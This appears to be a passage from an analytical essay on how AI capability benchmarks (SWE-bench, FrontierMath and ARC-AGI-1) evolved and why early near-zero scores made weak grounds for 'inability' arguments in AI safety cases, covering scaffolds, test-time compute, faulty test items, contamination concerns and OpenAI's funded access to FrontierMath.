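These gains can't simply be added together, because each depends on the others. Claude 3 Opus came out in the same month as Devin, and with keyword search and a single attempt it still scored near zero. With an agent scaffold, moving from one model to the next raised scores by tens of points. Judging by the table, scaffolds probably accounted for most of the gains up to the summer of 2024, and models for most of them afterwards, when scaffolds had become simple again. The scaffold behind the 49% score in October 2024 had a short prompt, a command line and a file editor. Anthropic, which built it, wrote that it wanted to leave as much control as possible to the model, and observed that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models did.

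### What the first results gave away

Besides the headline score, the October 2023 version of the SWE-bench paper reported several other numbers, including the apply rate, which is the share of a model's patches that the grader could apply to the code. It put Claude 2's apply rate at 29.86% with files found by keyword search and 47.00% with the right files. The final version gives 43.07% and 62.82%. The difference matches, to within a few patches, the number of patches that the grading software repaired before applying them, so the first version probably counted only patches that applied without repair.

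The share of patches that applied was far above the 2% to 5% of issues that Claude 2 resolved, but it was a poor guide to how many issues a model would resolve. In the final version of the paper, 51.74% of SWE-Llama 7b's patches apply with keyword search, more than Claude 2's, yet it resolves only 0.70% of the issues against Claude 2's 1.97%. When given the right files, SWE-Llama again has more patches that apply (65.52% against 62.82%) and resolves fewer issues (3.01% against 4.80%). It had been trained on thousands of patches and mostly learned the format.

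The apply rate is more useful for working out how often an applied patch resolved the issue. When GPT-4 had the right files, 76 of its patches applied unaided and 10 of those resolved the issue. That 13% was the highest share of the five models, compared with 10% for Claude 2. I would not rely on a hindsight estimate, but if a better way of editing files had got all of GPT-4's patches to apply, and the 13% had held, GPT-4 would have scored about 13%, close to what agents reached the following spring.

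There were only ten successes, and the patches that applied probably came from easier tasks. Counting the patches that the graders' software repaired also lowers the share to 10 of 195, about 5%.

Other results suggested that finding the right code was difficult. Claude 2's score rose from 1.96% to 4.80% when it was given the right files. Keyword search with a 27,000-token limit had found none of those files in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues also cut the files down to the lines that the human had changed and 15 lines on either side, Claude 2 reached 5.93% and GPT-4 3.40%. (That GPT-4 run covered all the tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the 1.74% from the quarter sample.) Claude 2 did worse with longer prompts, falling from 1.96% to 1.22% as the limit rose from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, even though keyword search found more of the right files.

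Scores rose much more than the two- or threefold gain, to about 6%, that a careful reader could have expected from better search. Devin had no help finding the files and still scored more than twice what Claude 2 had when given the right lines. Stronger models may explain part of the difference, since Claude 3 Opus reached 9.39% with the trimmed files. The rest presumably came from running the code and trying again, which none of the 2023 experiments allowed.

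The final version also sorts the partly successful patches. The counts below are for the setting with the right files.

| Model | Patches applied | Issue resolved | All fail-to-pass tests pass, but other tests break | Some fail-to-pass tests pass | No fail-to-pass test passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1,078 | 110 | 26 | 35 | 907 |
| GPT-4 (574 tasks) | 76 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 59 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 284 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 264 |
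| SWE-Llama 13b | 1,196 | 91 | 10 | 26 | 1,069 |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 1,257 | 69 | 17 | 34 | 1,137 |

Claude 2's patches made no failing test pass in 84% of cases, and only 61 patches fell between failure and success. A task's fail-to-pass fraction is the share of its fail-to-pass tests that pass after the patch. This fraction is 1 for the 136 patches that passed all of these tests and between 0 and 1 for the 35 that passed some. Claude 2's average over all 2,294 tasks therefore lies between 5.9% and 7.5%, hardly more than the 4.80% of issues it resolved. GPT-4's average lies between 2.3% and 3.0%. A safety reviewer in 2023 would have learned nearly the same thing from partial credit as from the headline score.

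The models also often solved different tasks. Given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama 13b resolved 91, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of SWE-Llama's 91. Together they solved about 163 tasks, or 7%, so one model's score on one attempt left out much of what the models of that autumn could do between them.

The most accurate warning was a qualitative remark by Jimenez and colleagues. After reading some of the partly successful patches, they judged that the models understood something of the task but could not see how other files depended on the code they changed. They suggested letting models run existing tests on their repairs and then decide whether to keep editing, which is roughly what Devin and its successors did. But the final version of the paper includes Claude 3 Opus, a model from March 2024, so the remark may be no older than Devin and cannot safely count as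 a forecast.

### Graded scores in later studies

The fail-to-pass fraction became more informative once agents could find and edit the right code. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 169 Verified tasks under two configurations of one scaffold. The first kept the whole history of the run in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, and stopped when the window was full. The second shortened old tool outputs as the window filled and intervened when the model repeated a failing command. With a deliberately small window of 20,480 tokens, the second configuration raised the average fail-to-pass fraction from 28% to 49% and the number of resolved tasks from 43 to 72.

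Here both measures moved together, so partial credit added little. On FeatureBench, a harder set of programming tasks, partial credit showed an improvement that the number of solved tasks did not. The model fully solved 2 of 183 tasks with the first configuration and 3 with the second, a meaningless difference. But its average fail-to-pass fraction rose from 10.5% to 19.6%, and the direction of the change was consistent enough across tasks that chance is a very unlikely explanation.

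Lewis developed the second configuration partly on tasks from the same families of benchmarks, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones. Its advantage also depended on the small window. At 262,144 tokens the two configurations had similar scores on Verified, so the gain came from easing a limit that the experimenter had imposed.

Studies of why agents fail also depend on the quality of the tasks. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) chose Verified, citing its reliability and realism. But if a task's tests reject correct repairs, such a study counts those repairs as failures and may wrongly conclude that the agent is weak at some stage of the work.

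### The inability argument in October 2023

At the end of October 2023, the strongest result was 1.96%, GPT-4 had solved none of 574 tasks, and no model had reached 6% even when shown the relevant code. The short form of the inability argument would have led to the conclusion that language models could not repair real software, apart from the simplest bugs.

As a claim about AI systems in general, this stopped being true after about five months, when Cognition announced Devin's result in March 2024. As a claim about GPT-4, it stopped being true by August 2024 at the latest, when the leaderboard listed the 28.3% score on Lite. It is still true of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with keyword search and a single attempt, but no safety decision could be based on that reading, because anyone trying to misuse the model could have ignored those conditions.

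The fuller argument would have had an immediate problem with elicitation. Jimenez and colleagues described their experiments as a baseline of the simplest approaches. Their fine-tuning might have reassured a reviewer, because SWE-Llama was trained on about 10,000 human repairs and still resolved under 1% of the issues with keyword search. But the SWE-Llama models were small, and they were trained on finished patches, with no examples of searching through a project, running a test or recovering from an error. This is one of the gaps in fine-tuning that Clymer and colleagues warn about.

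The buffer would also have needed to be very large. The best score on the original tasks rose from 1.96% to 20% in ten months, so a buffer for one year of better scaffolds and models had to allow for at least a tenfold rise. Under the ten-step formula, a rise that large requires per-step success to increase only from about 0.68 to 0.85.

### How much of the rise was real

Doubts about the later scores concern the tasks, the models' training data and what a pass means. Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that 5% to 10% of the Verified tasks were faulty. They had examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems could solve, and judged 14 invalid.

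OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and published the results in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* in February 2026. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that at least 59.4% of the tasks had flawed tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. If no correct repair could pass these tests, a system could score at most about 84%, unless it matched a faulty test by luck or remembered the original repair. The scores of about 80% at the end of 2025 were already close to that limit.

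The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. The tasks are public, and Brand and Denain note that half of the Verified issues date from 2020 or earlier. The problem had looked small in 2023, when Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of issues from before that year and 4.23% of later ones, showing no clear advantage on code it might have read. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed".

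Neither finding means the October 2023 verdict still holds. Faulty tests reject correct repairs, which lowers scores, and they did so in 2023 too. Training data cannot explain gains from a better scaffold on an unchanged model, such as GPT-4o's rise from 23% to 33.2%. Memorization is a more serious concern for the rise from about 50% to about 80%, which came mostly from newer models, and no published figure shows how much of that rise came from recall rather than skill.

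METR tested whether patches that pass the automated grader would also satisfy the projects' maintainers. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI patches without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. To account for strict reviewing, METR also had them review 47 human patches that their projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR scaled the AI results accordingly. The adjusted acceptance rate for AI patches was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. For the five models together, the adjusted rate was roughly 32%, compared with an automated score of 56%.

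The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. The share of patches that maintainers would merge barely moved between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many tasks that the older model had failed outright now had a working but badly written patch. The automated score counts such patches as successes, while the merge rate does not. METR also found signs that the merge rate was growing 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, though the result weakens when the comparison includes only the leading model of each period.

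Each agent had one attempt and no reviewer's comments, whereas a human programmer usually gets to revise. METR thinks better prompts and more elicitation would probably remove many of the complaints about quality, and it does not claim that the agents are unable to satisfy a maintainer.

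## FrontierMath: advanced mathematics problems with no partial credit

Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on 8 November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes original, unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians, and reports that a typical one takes a specialist hours or days. A wrong answer leaves almost no evidence of progress, whereas a grader can check whether a failed SWE-bench patch applied and how many tests it fixed.

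Every problem has a definite answer, such as a large whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression, which a script can check. The answers are complicated enough that a model should have less than a 1% chance of guessing one without doing the mathematics. Models can write and run Python code while they work, and they submit a short Python function that returns the answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, scoring is all-or-nothing, and a missing answer counts as wrong. This scoring can be too strict, but it can also be too generous, because the script doesn't check a proof and a model may reach the right answer by a shortcut it couldn't justify.

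Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* sorts the problems by difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics. In 2025 the first three tiers had 300 problems. Epoch AI made ten of them public and reported scores on the other 290. Tier 4, released that July, had 50 problems, two of them public.

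For the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-preview, an early version of o1. None solved more than 2% of the problems. The best models already scored above 90% on two older mathematics tests, GSM-8K and MATH. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at some of the hardest problems, thought that in the near term only an expert in the area could solve them, or perhaps a graduate student in a related field using AI and algebra software.

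### Two scores for o3

On 20 December 2024, six weeks after FrontierMath's launch, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%, against a previous best of 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI's own test gave a score close to 10%, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3*. There was a similar gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for a smaller model, o3-mini.

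| Model | OpenAI's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25.2% (prerelease version) | About 10% (released version) |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 32% | 11% |

Sampling error is too small to explain either gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 14%.

The o3 model itself had changed. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use, Candid.Technology reported.

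Reasoning time probably mattered too. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 essay by a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, relays a comment from Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician. Glazer said that OpenAI got its results with far longer reasoning than users could buy, and that the model often used the extra time to catch its own mistakes. OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each also included a lower score, of 10% or less, but outsiders could not tell exactly what accounted for the difference.

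Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gaps: a more powerful scaffold at OpenAI, more test-time compute, or a different selection of problems. OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used the later set of 290. A rough calculation limits how much the selection can explain. OpenAI's score of 25.2% for o3 means it solved about 45 of the 180 problems. If all 180 were in the larger set and o3 solved none of the 110 new ones, it would still score about 16%. If the ten problems that Epoch AI made public all came from the 45, the figure drops to 12%, which is within sampling error of Epoch AI's 10%. An extreme difference in difficulty could therefore just about account for o3's gap. The same calculation for o3-mini gives at least 17%, well above Epoch AI's 11%, so something else must have contributed to that model's gap.

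Python access alone is not a good explanation, since Epoch AI's scaffold also let models run code. Nobody has published runs that change these conditions one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, the test on which it reported the record. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the company commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the statements and solutions. The exception was a set of 50 problems, still in preparation, for which OpenAI would get only the statements. The contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the company's role without permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying, and Epoch AI later said it should have been more open with them.

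The Decoder reported that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the held-out problems. In Fortune, Meyer (2025) quoted Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, who argued that nobody should take the results seriously unless OpenAI disclosed what it had done with its access.

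A company that can see the problems can benefit even without training on them, because it can choose prompts, tools and stopping rules that suit them.

The held-out problems allow a check on later models, though not on the December run of o3. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen. Neither gap was statistically significant. If most of the score had come from memorised solutions, the model should have done consistently worse on the held-out problems, and it didn't. With only 53 held-out solutions in the lower tiers, the check could still miss a moderate advantage.

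### What could have given warning

As of 19 December 2024, six models had scored 2% or less on FrontierMath, and no higher scores were on record. The models had solved too few problems to break down their scores by tier or to distinguish between models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview.

Scores rose earlier on the AIME, an easier American school competition that allows 12 minutes per problem on average and, as FrontierMath often does, asks for whole-number answers. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, solved most AIME problems, while GPT-4o solved very few. This was good evidence that such training could produce a large gain on problems with a checkable answer, and it came about three months before the jump on FrontierMath.

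The AIME result was also easy to dismiss. Besiroglu and colleagues had used the high scores on older tests to show how much harder FrontierMath was, and o1-preview had made no visible gain there. The AIME result showed that mathematical reasoning was improving quickly, but not how much more it had to improve before FrontierMath scores would rise.

Differences between tiers became measurable only after the jump, and the two available measurements conflict. Epoch AI found that o3-mini, at medium effort, solved far more of Tier 1 than of Tiers 2 and 3. Ideally, an early warning would show this pattern, with the easy problems solved first. But OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort solved more than 28% of Tier 3, almost as much as its 32% overall. If OpenAI's figure is right, the tiers did not measure difficulty for AI.

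Models might have solved more problems with repeated runs. In October 2025, when the best score on a single run had reached 29%, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counted the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 that models had solved at least once across repeated runs.

| Number of runs | Problems GPT-5 solved at least once | Problems ChatGPT Agent solved at least once |
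|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 (29%) | 80 (27%) |
| 4 | 114 (39%) | 117 (40%) |
| 16 | 130 (45%) | 142 (49%) |
| 32 | 134 (46%) | Not run |

Two runs of GPT-5 together solved 35% of the problems. They would have solved about half if GPT-5 had had the same 29% chance on every problem. Instead, it solved some problems reliably and others inconsistently, and was apparently unable to solve the rest, so each doubling of the number of runs added fewer newly solved problems than the one before. Epoch AI estimated that the total would level off below 50% however many times GPT-5 ran.

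Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each, after an earlier 32. It solved none of them, although 132 failed attempts don't prove that GPT-5 can't solve a problem.

Epoch AI found that, across all its runs of different models, 165 of the 290 problems (57%) had been solved at least once. It sorted the runs into six groups, and at least two groups solved 140 of the 165 problems, so the models mostly succeeded on the same ones. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that nothing else had solved, probably because it was the only system with web search and some problems depend on obscure published results. GPT-5's 32 runs added one problem to the total.

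In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the same tiers. The best single run in October had scored 29%, but models had together solved 57% of the problems by then, so the combined figure would have been more useful to a safety reviewer for predicting the next generation's performance. Epoch AI had suggested checking whether new gains came from problems that some model had already solved, which would mean better reliability, or from problems that no model had solved, which would mean new ability. It reported that GPT-5.4 solved only one Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before.

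Human contestants show a similar difference between one attempt and many. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, mentions a competition at MIT in which about 40 strong undergraduates and experts attempted 23 problems from Tiers 1 to 3. The teams solved 19% of the problems on average and 35% between them.

### How to read a percentage

o3's 25% score in December was hard to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Glazer told its writer he expected o3, based on that score, to win an easy gold medal at the IMO. The writer then tried o3-mini, whose 32% suggested similar ability, on competition problems that require proofs. To the writer's knowledge, it could not solve any recent IMO problem, and it did somewhat worse than the writer had in ninth grade. It repeatedly got even the final answer wrong on a puzzle about a jumping grasshopper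 that four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader in Hungary had solved.

The essay's explanation is that many FrontierMath problems turned out to need few ideas. Because the answer has to be a number or a similar object, problem-setters struggle to write problems that require creative reasoning. The difficulty may lie in knowing an obscure theorem or calculating without error, and a language model with Python is better suited to both than most people are. So a problem that experts rate as hard can be easy for AI.

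If so, a score mixes two kinds of problem in unknown proportions. In the essay's example, a later model scores 60%, up from about 30%. The gain could mean that the model had solved the remaining simple problems, or that it had begun to solve the ones that need real ideas. Nobody outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could look at the problems to find out.

The comparison should be discounted somewhat because the writer used an informal sample of problems and the ordinary chat version of o3-mini, without OpenAI's longer reasoning. The writer added Glazer's comment about the effect of that reasoning only after publication. But a FrontierMath contributor who replied to the essay agreed with its general point. This contributor had worked hard to make answers impossible to guess, and said that another contributor, Daniel Litt, had taken that requirement less seriously. Such differences between contributors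 could also explain why OpenAI saw so little difference between the tiers.

### The verdict in November 2024

In November 2024, a reviewer relying on the short inability argument would have concluded that language models could not do advanced mathematics. FrontierMath is not directly connected to a particular harm, but the reasoning is the same as for a dangerous skill.

Going by the 25% score, the conclusion held for less than six weeks, and the best score rose more than twelvefold. Going by the 10% score, it held for about five months, until the public release of o3, and the best score rose at least fivefold. OpenAI's o4-mini, which Epoch AI tested at the same time, scored between 15% and 19%, so Epoch AI's results alone were enough to overturn the conclusion in April 2025.

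In a safety case, an inability argument about the public product could reasonably use Epoch AI's 10% score, since ordinary users could not get the longer reasoning behind the higher score. An argument about what OpenAI's staff could do with the model inside the company would have to use the 25% score, because Epoch AI's test did not cover the stronger system.

A narrower conclusion, that models lacked the skills for research-level mathematics, would have held up better. A 10% score could come mostly from Tier 1, and the failures on proofs suggest that the high scores did not carry over to other kinds of mathematics. But the launch result alone could not have supported this conclusion, because models had failed almost everything, including the undergraduate problems.

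The fuller argument had better initial support here than with SWE-bench. Besiroglu and colleagues gave the models Python, time to think and the chance to revise, so the near-zero scores did not come from a crude test. But they did not report fine-tuning the models on similar problems, which Clymer and colleagues would require. The claim that failure would persist was weaker still. OpenAI had introduced a new kind of training only two months earlier, and a buffer based on progress before o1 would probably have been too small.

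### Tier 4 and the faulty problems

Tier 4 repeated the pattern with harder problems. In July 2025, soon after its launch, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that o4-mini led with 6.3% while most leading models scored zero. o4-mini had solved three of the 48 problems, too few to show that it was better than a model that solved none. Some of the low scores were also partly due to server errors, which affected 8 of the 48 problems when Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 and usually counted as failures.

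| Date | System | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | Original | 6.3% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | Original | 48% |
| June 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | Corrected | About 76% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | About 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

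In the autumn of 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By then, models had solved nine of the 48 problems (19%) at least once. Five of GPT-5 Pro's eight were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI, so access to the problems does not explain its results.

Digital Applied notes that Google's system, which scored 48% in May 2026, ran without the limits on computation that other models had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, which noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives more precisely as 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems left in the corrected set.

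The corrections make it harder to read the table as one trend. At launch in 2024, second reviews of a sample suggested that about 1 in 20 problems was faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1-3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4.

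Errors of this kind mostly lower scores, because the grader compares a right answer with a wrong key. In one public problem, a mistake in the statement changed the answer, and several models correctly solved the problem as Epoch AI had worded it. On Tier 4, a faulty grader rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2. Before that, the essay's writer had noticed within five minutes that the first public sample problem, published four months earlier, made no sense as stated.

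Digital Applied collected scores for two systems on both versions of Tier 4. Google's system rose from 48% to about 76%, and GPT-5.5 from about 35% to 72.5%. The corrections alone can't quite explain GPT-5.5's rise. It had solved about 17 of the original 48 problems. If it had failed all seven removed problems, and all 12 corrected ones had changed from failures to successes, it would have solved 29 of 41, or 71%. That best case is unlikely, so chance or a difference between the two runs probably contributed. Digital Applied took the figures from different sources and dates, so they are rough.

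About 28 points of the rise from 48% to 97.6% therefore appeared when Google's system was scored on the corrected set, and the other 22 are the gap between that system and GPT-6 Astra. The earlier rise, from 6.3% in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026, does not depend on the June corrections. The problems stayed nearly the same over that period, though Epoch AI fixed two in January 2026 and adjusted the affected scores.

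The errors change the size of the scores in the first jump, but not the conclusion that models improved substantially from near zero. If 42% of the problems were faulty in 2024 too, and no model could score on a faulty one, a launch score of 2% on the whole set would be about 3.4% on the sound problems, which is still near zero. OpenAI's 25.2% would become about 43%, and Epoch AI's 10% about 17%, so the later models would have been stronger than their scores suggested.

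The errors do more damage to Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. Epoch expected that repeated runs of all existing models would solve at most 70% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3. It attributed 10 points of the remaining 30% to faulty problems and judged the other 20 to be probably beyond those models. More than 30% of the problems were in fact faulty. Some of these may have been solvable anyway, but a reviewer who took the 20% as a measure of what AI could not do would have been counting errors in the answer key as limits of the models.

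The corrected Tier 4 has the opposite problem from the original, because once a model solves 40 of the 41 problems, the test can barely measure further improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on the 68 open conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*.

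## ARC-AGI-1: grid puzzles, from 5 percent to 75.7 percent

Most people can solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle without training. The computer scientist François Chollet wrote the puzzles by hand and published them in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. The puzzles rely only on ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting, and require no language or facts about the world.

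Here is an invented puzzle in the same style. Each of three example pairs shows a grid of coloured rectangles on a black background, then the same grid with the largest rectangle turned red. The test is a new grid with different rectangles, perhaps on a bigger background. The solver must write out the whole answer grid, with the largest rectangle in red and everything else unchanged. Real puzzles usually have about three example pairs, and every puzzle follows a different rule. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Language models usually receive the colours as digits.

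The solver gets two attempts at each test grid. An answer must match the expected grid in size and in every cell, and "there is no partial success," according to *MADIL* (2025), a paper on a method for solving the puzzles. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private set of puzzles and between them solved every one, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Average human scores on other sets are lower, at around 85%.

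### Five years of scores

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 100 puzzles that it calls semi-private. It doesn't publish them, but the companies could in principle keep copies, because the puzzles pass through their servers. Another 400 evaluation puzzles are public and seem easier. GPT-4o scored 9% on those and 5% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*.

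| Date | System | How it worked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Answered directly | 0% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Answered directly | 2% |
| Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | Answered directly | 5% |
| Mid-2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Answered directly | 14% |
| Mid-2024 | GPT-4o with Greenblatt's scaffold | Sampled 2,048 programs | 43% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Reasoned at length, one pass | 18% |
| December 2024 | o1, high effort | Reasoned at length, one pass | 35% |
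| December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Berman's scaffold | Sampled and revised up to 500 programs | 53.6% |
| 20 December 2024 | o3 preview | 6 long samples | 75.7% |
| 20 December 2024 | o3 preview | 1,024 long samples | 87.5% |
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | Reasoned at length | 53% |

GPT-4's 2% comes from a list by ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop, which Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI reproduced in *OpenAI's o3: The grand finale of AI in 2024*. The list also gives about 50% for o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1. Its scores don't all seem to come from the same set of puzzles, since its 21% for o1-preview matches that model's score on the public set.

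### Chollet's explanation of the plateau

Chollet's explanation, in ARC Prize's announcement of the o3 result, treats a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves whichever program fits and runs it on the input. This can make a model extremely good at familiar tasks, but a new puzzle requires combining stored programs into a new one, which the GPT models could not do while answering.

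On this account, a bigger GPT-4 trained on more data would have had a larger store but the same problem. Chollet wrote that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced o3's results. He also pointed out that simply enumerating programs, without a language model, had beaten the GPT models years earlier.

He guessed that o3 succeeded by searching through many possible chains of thought, guided by a second model that judges them, to build a new program in words for each puzzle. He said this fixed a fundamental limitation of language models, and took o3's gain over the GPT series as proof that "architecture is everything".

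### Searching for programs

A competitor with the username icecuber won the first ARC competition, in 2020, with a program that used no language model. Programs like this one chain together ready-made grid operations and keep the chains that reproduce the example pairs. Icecuber's program scored 20% on the private puzzles at the time and later 17% on the semi-private ones, more than three times GPT-4o's score. Chollet and colleagues also found that 49% of the private puzzles were solved by at least one 2020 entry.

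By 2020 it was clear that search with an automatic check could solve about half of the test. When ARC Prize introduced the public leaderboard, it wrote that unlimited search would solve ARC-AGI and would not be very expensive for someone with a data centre. In September 2024, however, it estimated that this would require more than 100 million programs per puzzle and called it impractical.

A language model can propose better candidate programs than blind enumeration. Greenblatt's scaffold used GPT-4o this way and scored 43% on the semi-private set. Jeremy Berman, a start-up founder, then built a scaffold that evolved the programs. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes how he asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a batch of Python programs, ran each on the example pairs, and ranked them by how many examples they solved completely. He used the number of correct cells to rank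 ties and failures, then asked the model to improve the best programs. To avoid losing useful ideas, some prompts combined several programs, chosen so that at least one solved each example.

The model wrote up to 500 programs per puzzle in this way and scored 53.6%, against 14% when it answered directly. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported the result on 18 December, two days before the o3 announcement. It also reported 47.5% for a team from MIT and Cornell, whose system combined program writing with test-time training, in which a model is trained further on each new puzzle's examples before it answers. The team had also trained its system on 400,000 synthetic puzzles.

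These results count against the strict reading of Chollet's claim. Greenblatt's scaffold had GPT-4o generate and refine candidate programs, so for every puzzle it solved, the model had written a working program for an unfamiliar rule, possibly after revising an earlier attempt. GPT-4o's 5% score did not reveal this ability, because a model that rarely writes a working program will usually fail in two attempts but can still succeed at least once in 2,048.

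Chollet could reply that thousands of attempts and an outside check are the kind of search he said was missing, and he had recommended program search guided by a language model as the best path forward. That is a fair account of how the puzzles get solved, but a safety reviewer has less reason to care which part of the system is responsible, since anyone who could pay for GPT-4o could also build the search.

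### o1 as a halfway point

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and within a day ARC Prize had tested it with the same simple prompt it used for other models. The model scored 18% on 100 puzzles, too close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14% to count as a lead. It was also slower, taking 70 hours on the 400 public puzzles, while Claude and GPT-4o each took 30 minutes.

ARC Prize concluded that o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and expected systems like it to keep struggling with problems that need new reasoning on the fly. Fourteen weeks later, the o3 preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. The forecast was an informed one, since ARC Prize's founders, Knoop and Chollet, knew the benchmark as well as anyone.

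The same post also contained contrary evidence. OpenAI had published a chart in which o1's accuracy on the AIME rose by a steady amount each time test-time compute was multiplied by a fixed factor. Greenblatt had found the same relationship on ARC between accuracy and the number of programs. ARC Prize noted the match but said that any brute-force search produces a curve of that shape, so the curve alone did not show that o1 was getting smarter.

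ARC Prize later published cost figures that show how the scores related to compute. The o1 costs come from its *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), and the o3 preview costs are its latest estimates, based on a price of $80 per million tokens.

| System | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low effort | 7,000 | $0.43 | 20.5% |
| o1, medium effort | 13,000 | $0.79 | 31% |
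| o1, high effort | 22,000 | $1.31 | 35% |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

Between low and high effort, o1 gained about 9 points for each doubling of its tokens. At 335,000 tokens, that trend would have reached about 70%, close to the o3 preview's 75.7%. This extrapolation was made in hindsight from three data points, and the line would pass 100% long before 57 million tokens. The o3 preview's two scores imply a gain of only 1.6 points per doubling. Still, the extrapolation suggests that the preview's score was less of a departure from o1 than from GPT-4o.

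### Was a new method needed?

Lambert rejected the idea that o3 searches through chains of thought. He argued that the simplest explanation was a scaled-up o1 recipe, meaning a language model trained with more reinforcement learning (rewarding correct results), perhaps on a larger base model. On the test, o3 would then answer each question several times and submit the most common answer.

The token counts fit his account. In both runs the preview wrote about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the roughly 172-fold difference in compute came from taking more samples rather than longer ones. A language model can write 56,000 tokens in one go. The counts don't rule out a search inside each sample, though, and OpenAI has not published the details. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has worked on ARC-style tests, wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), posted the day after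 the announcement, that she was not sure which of the two accounts was right.

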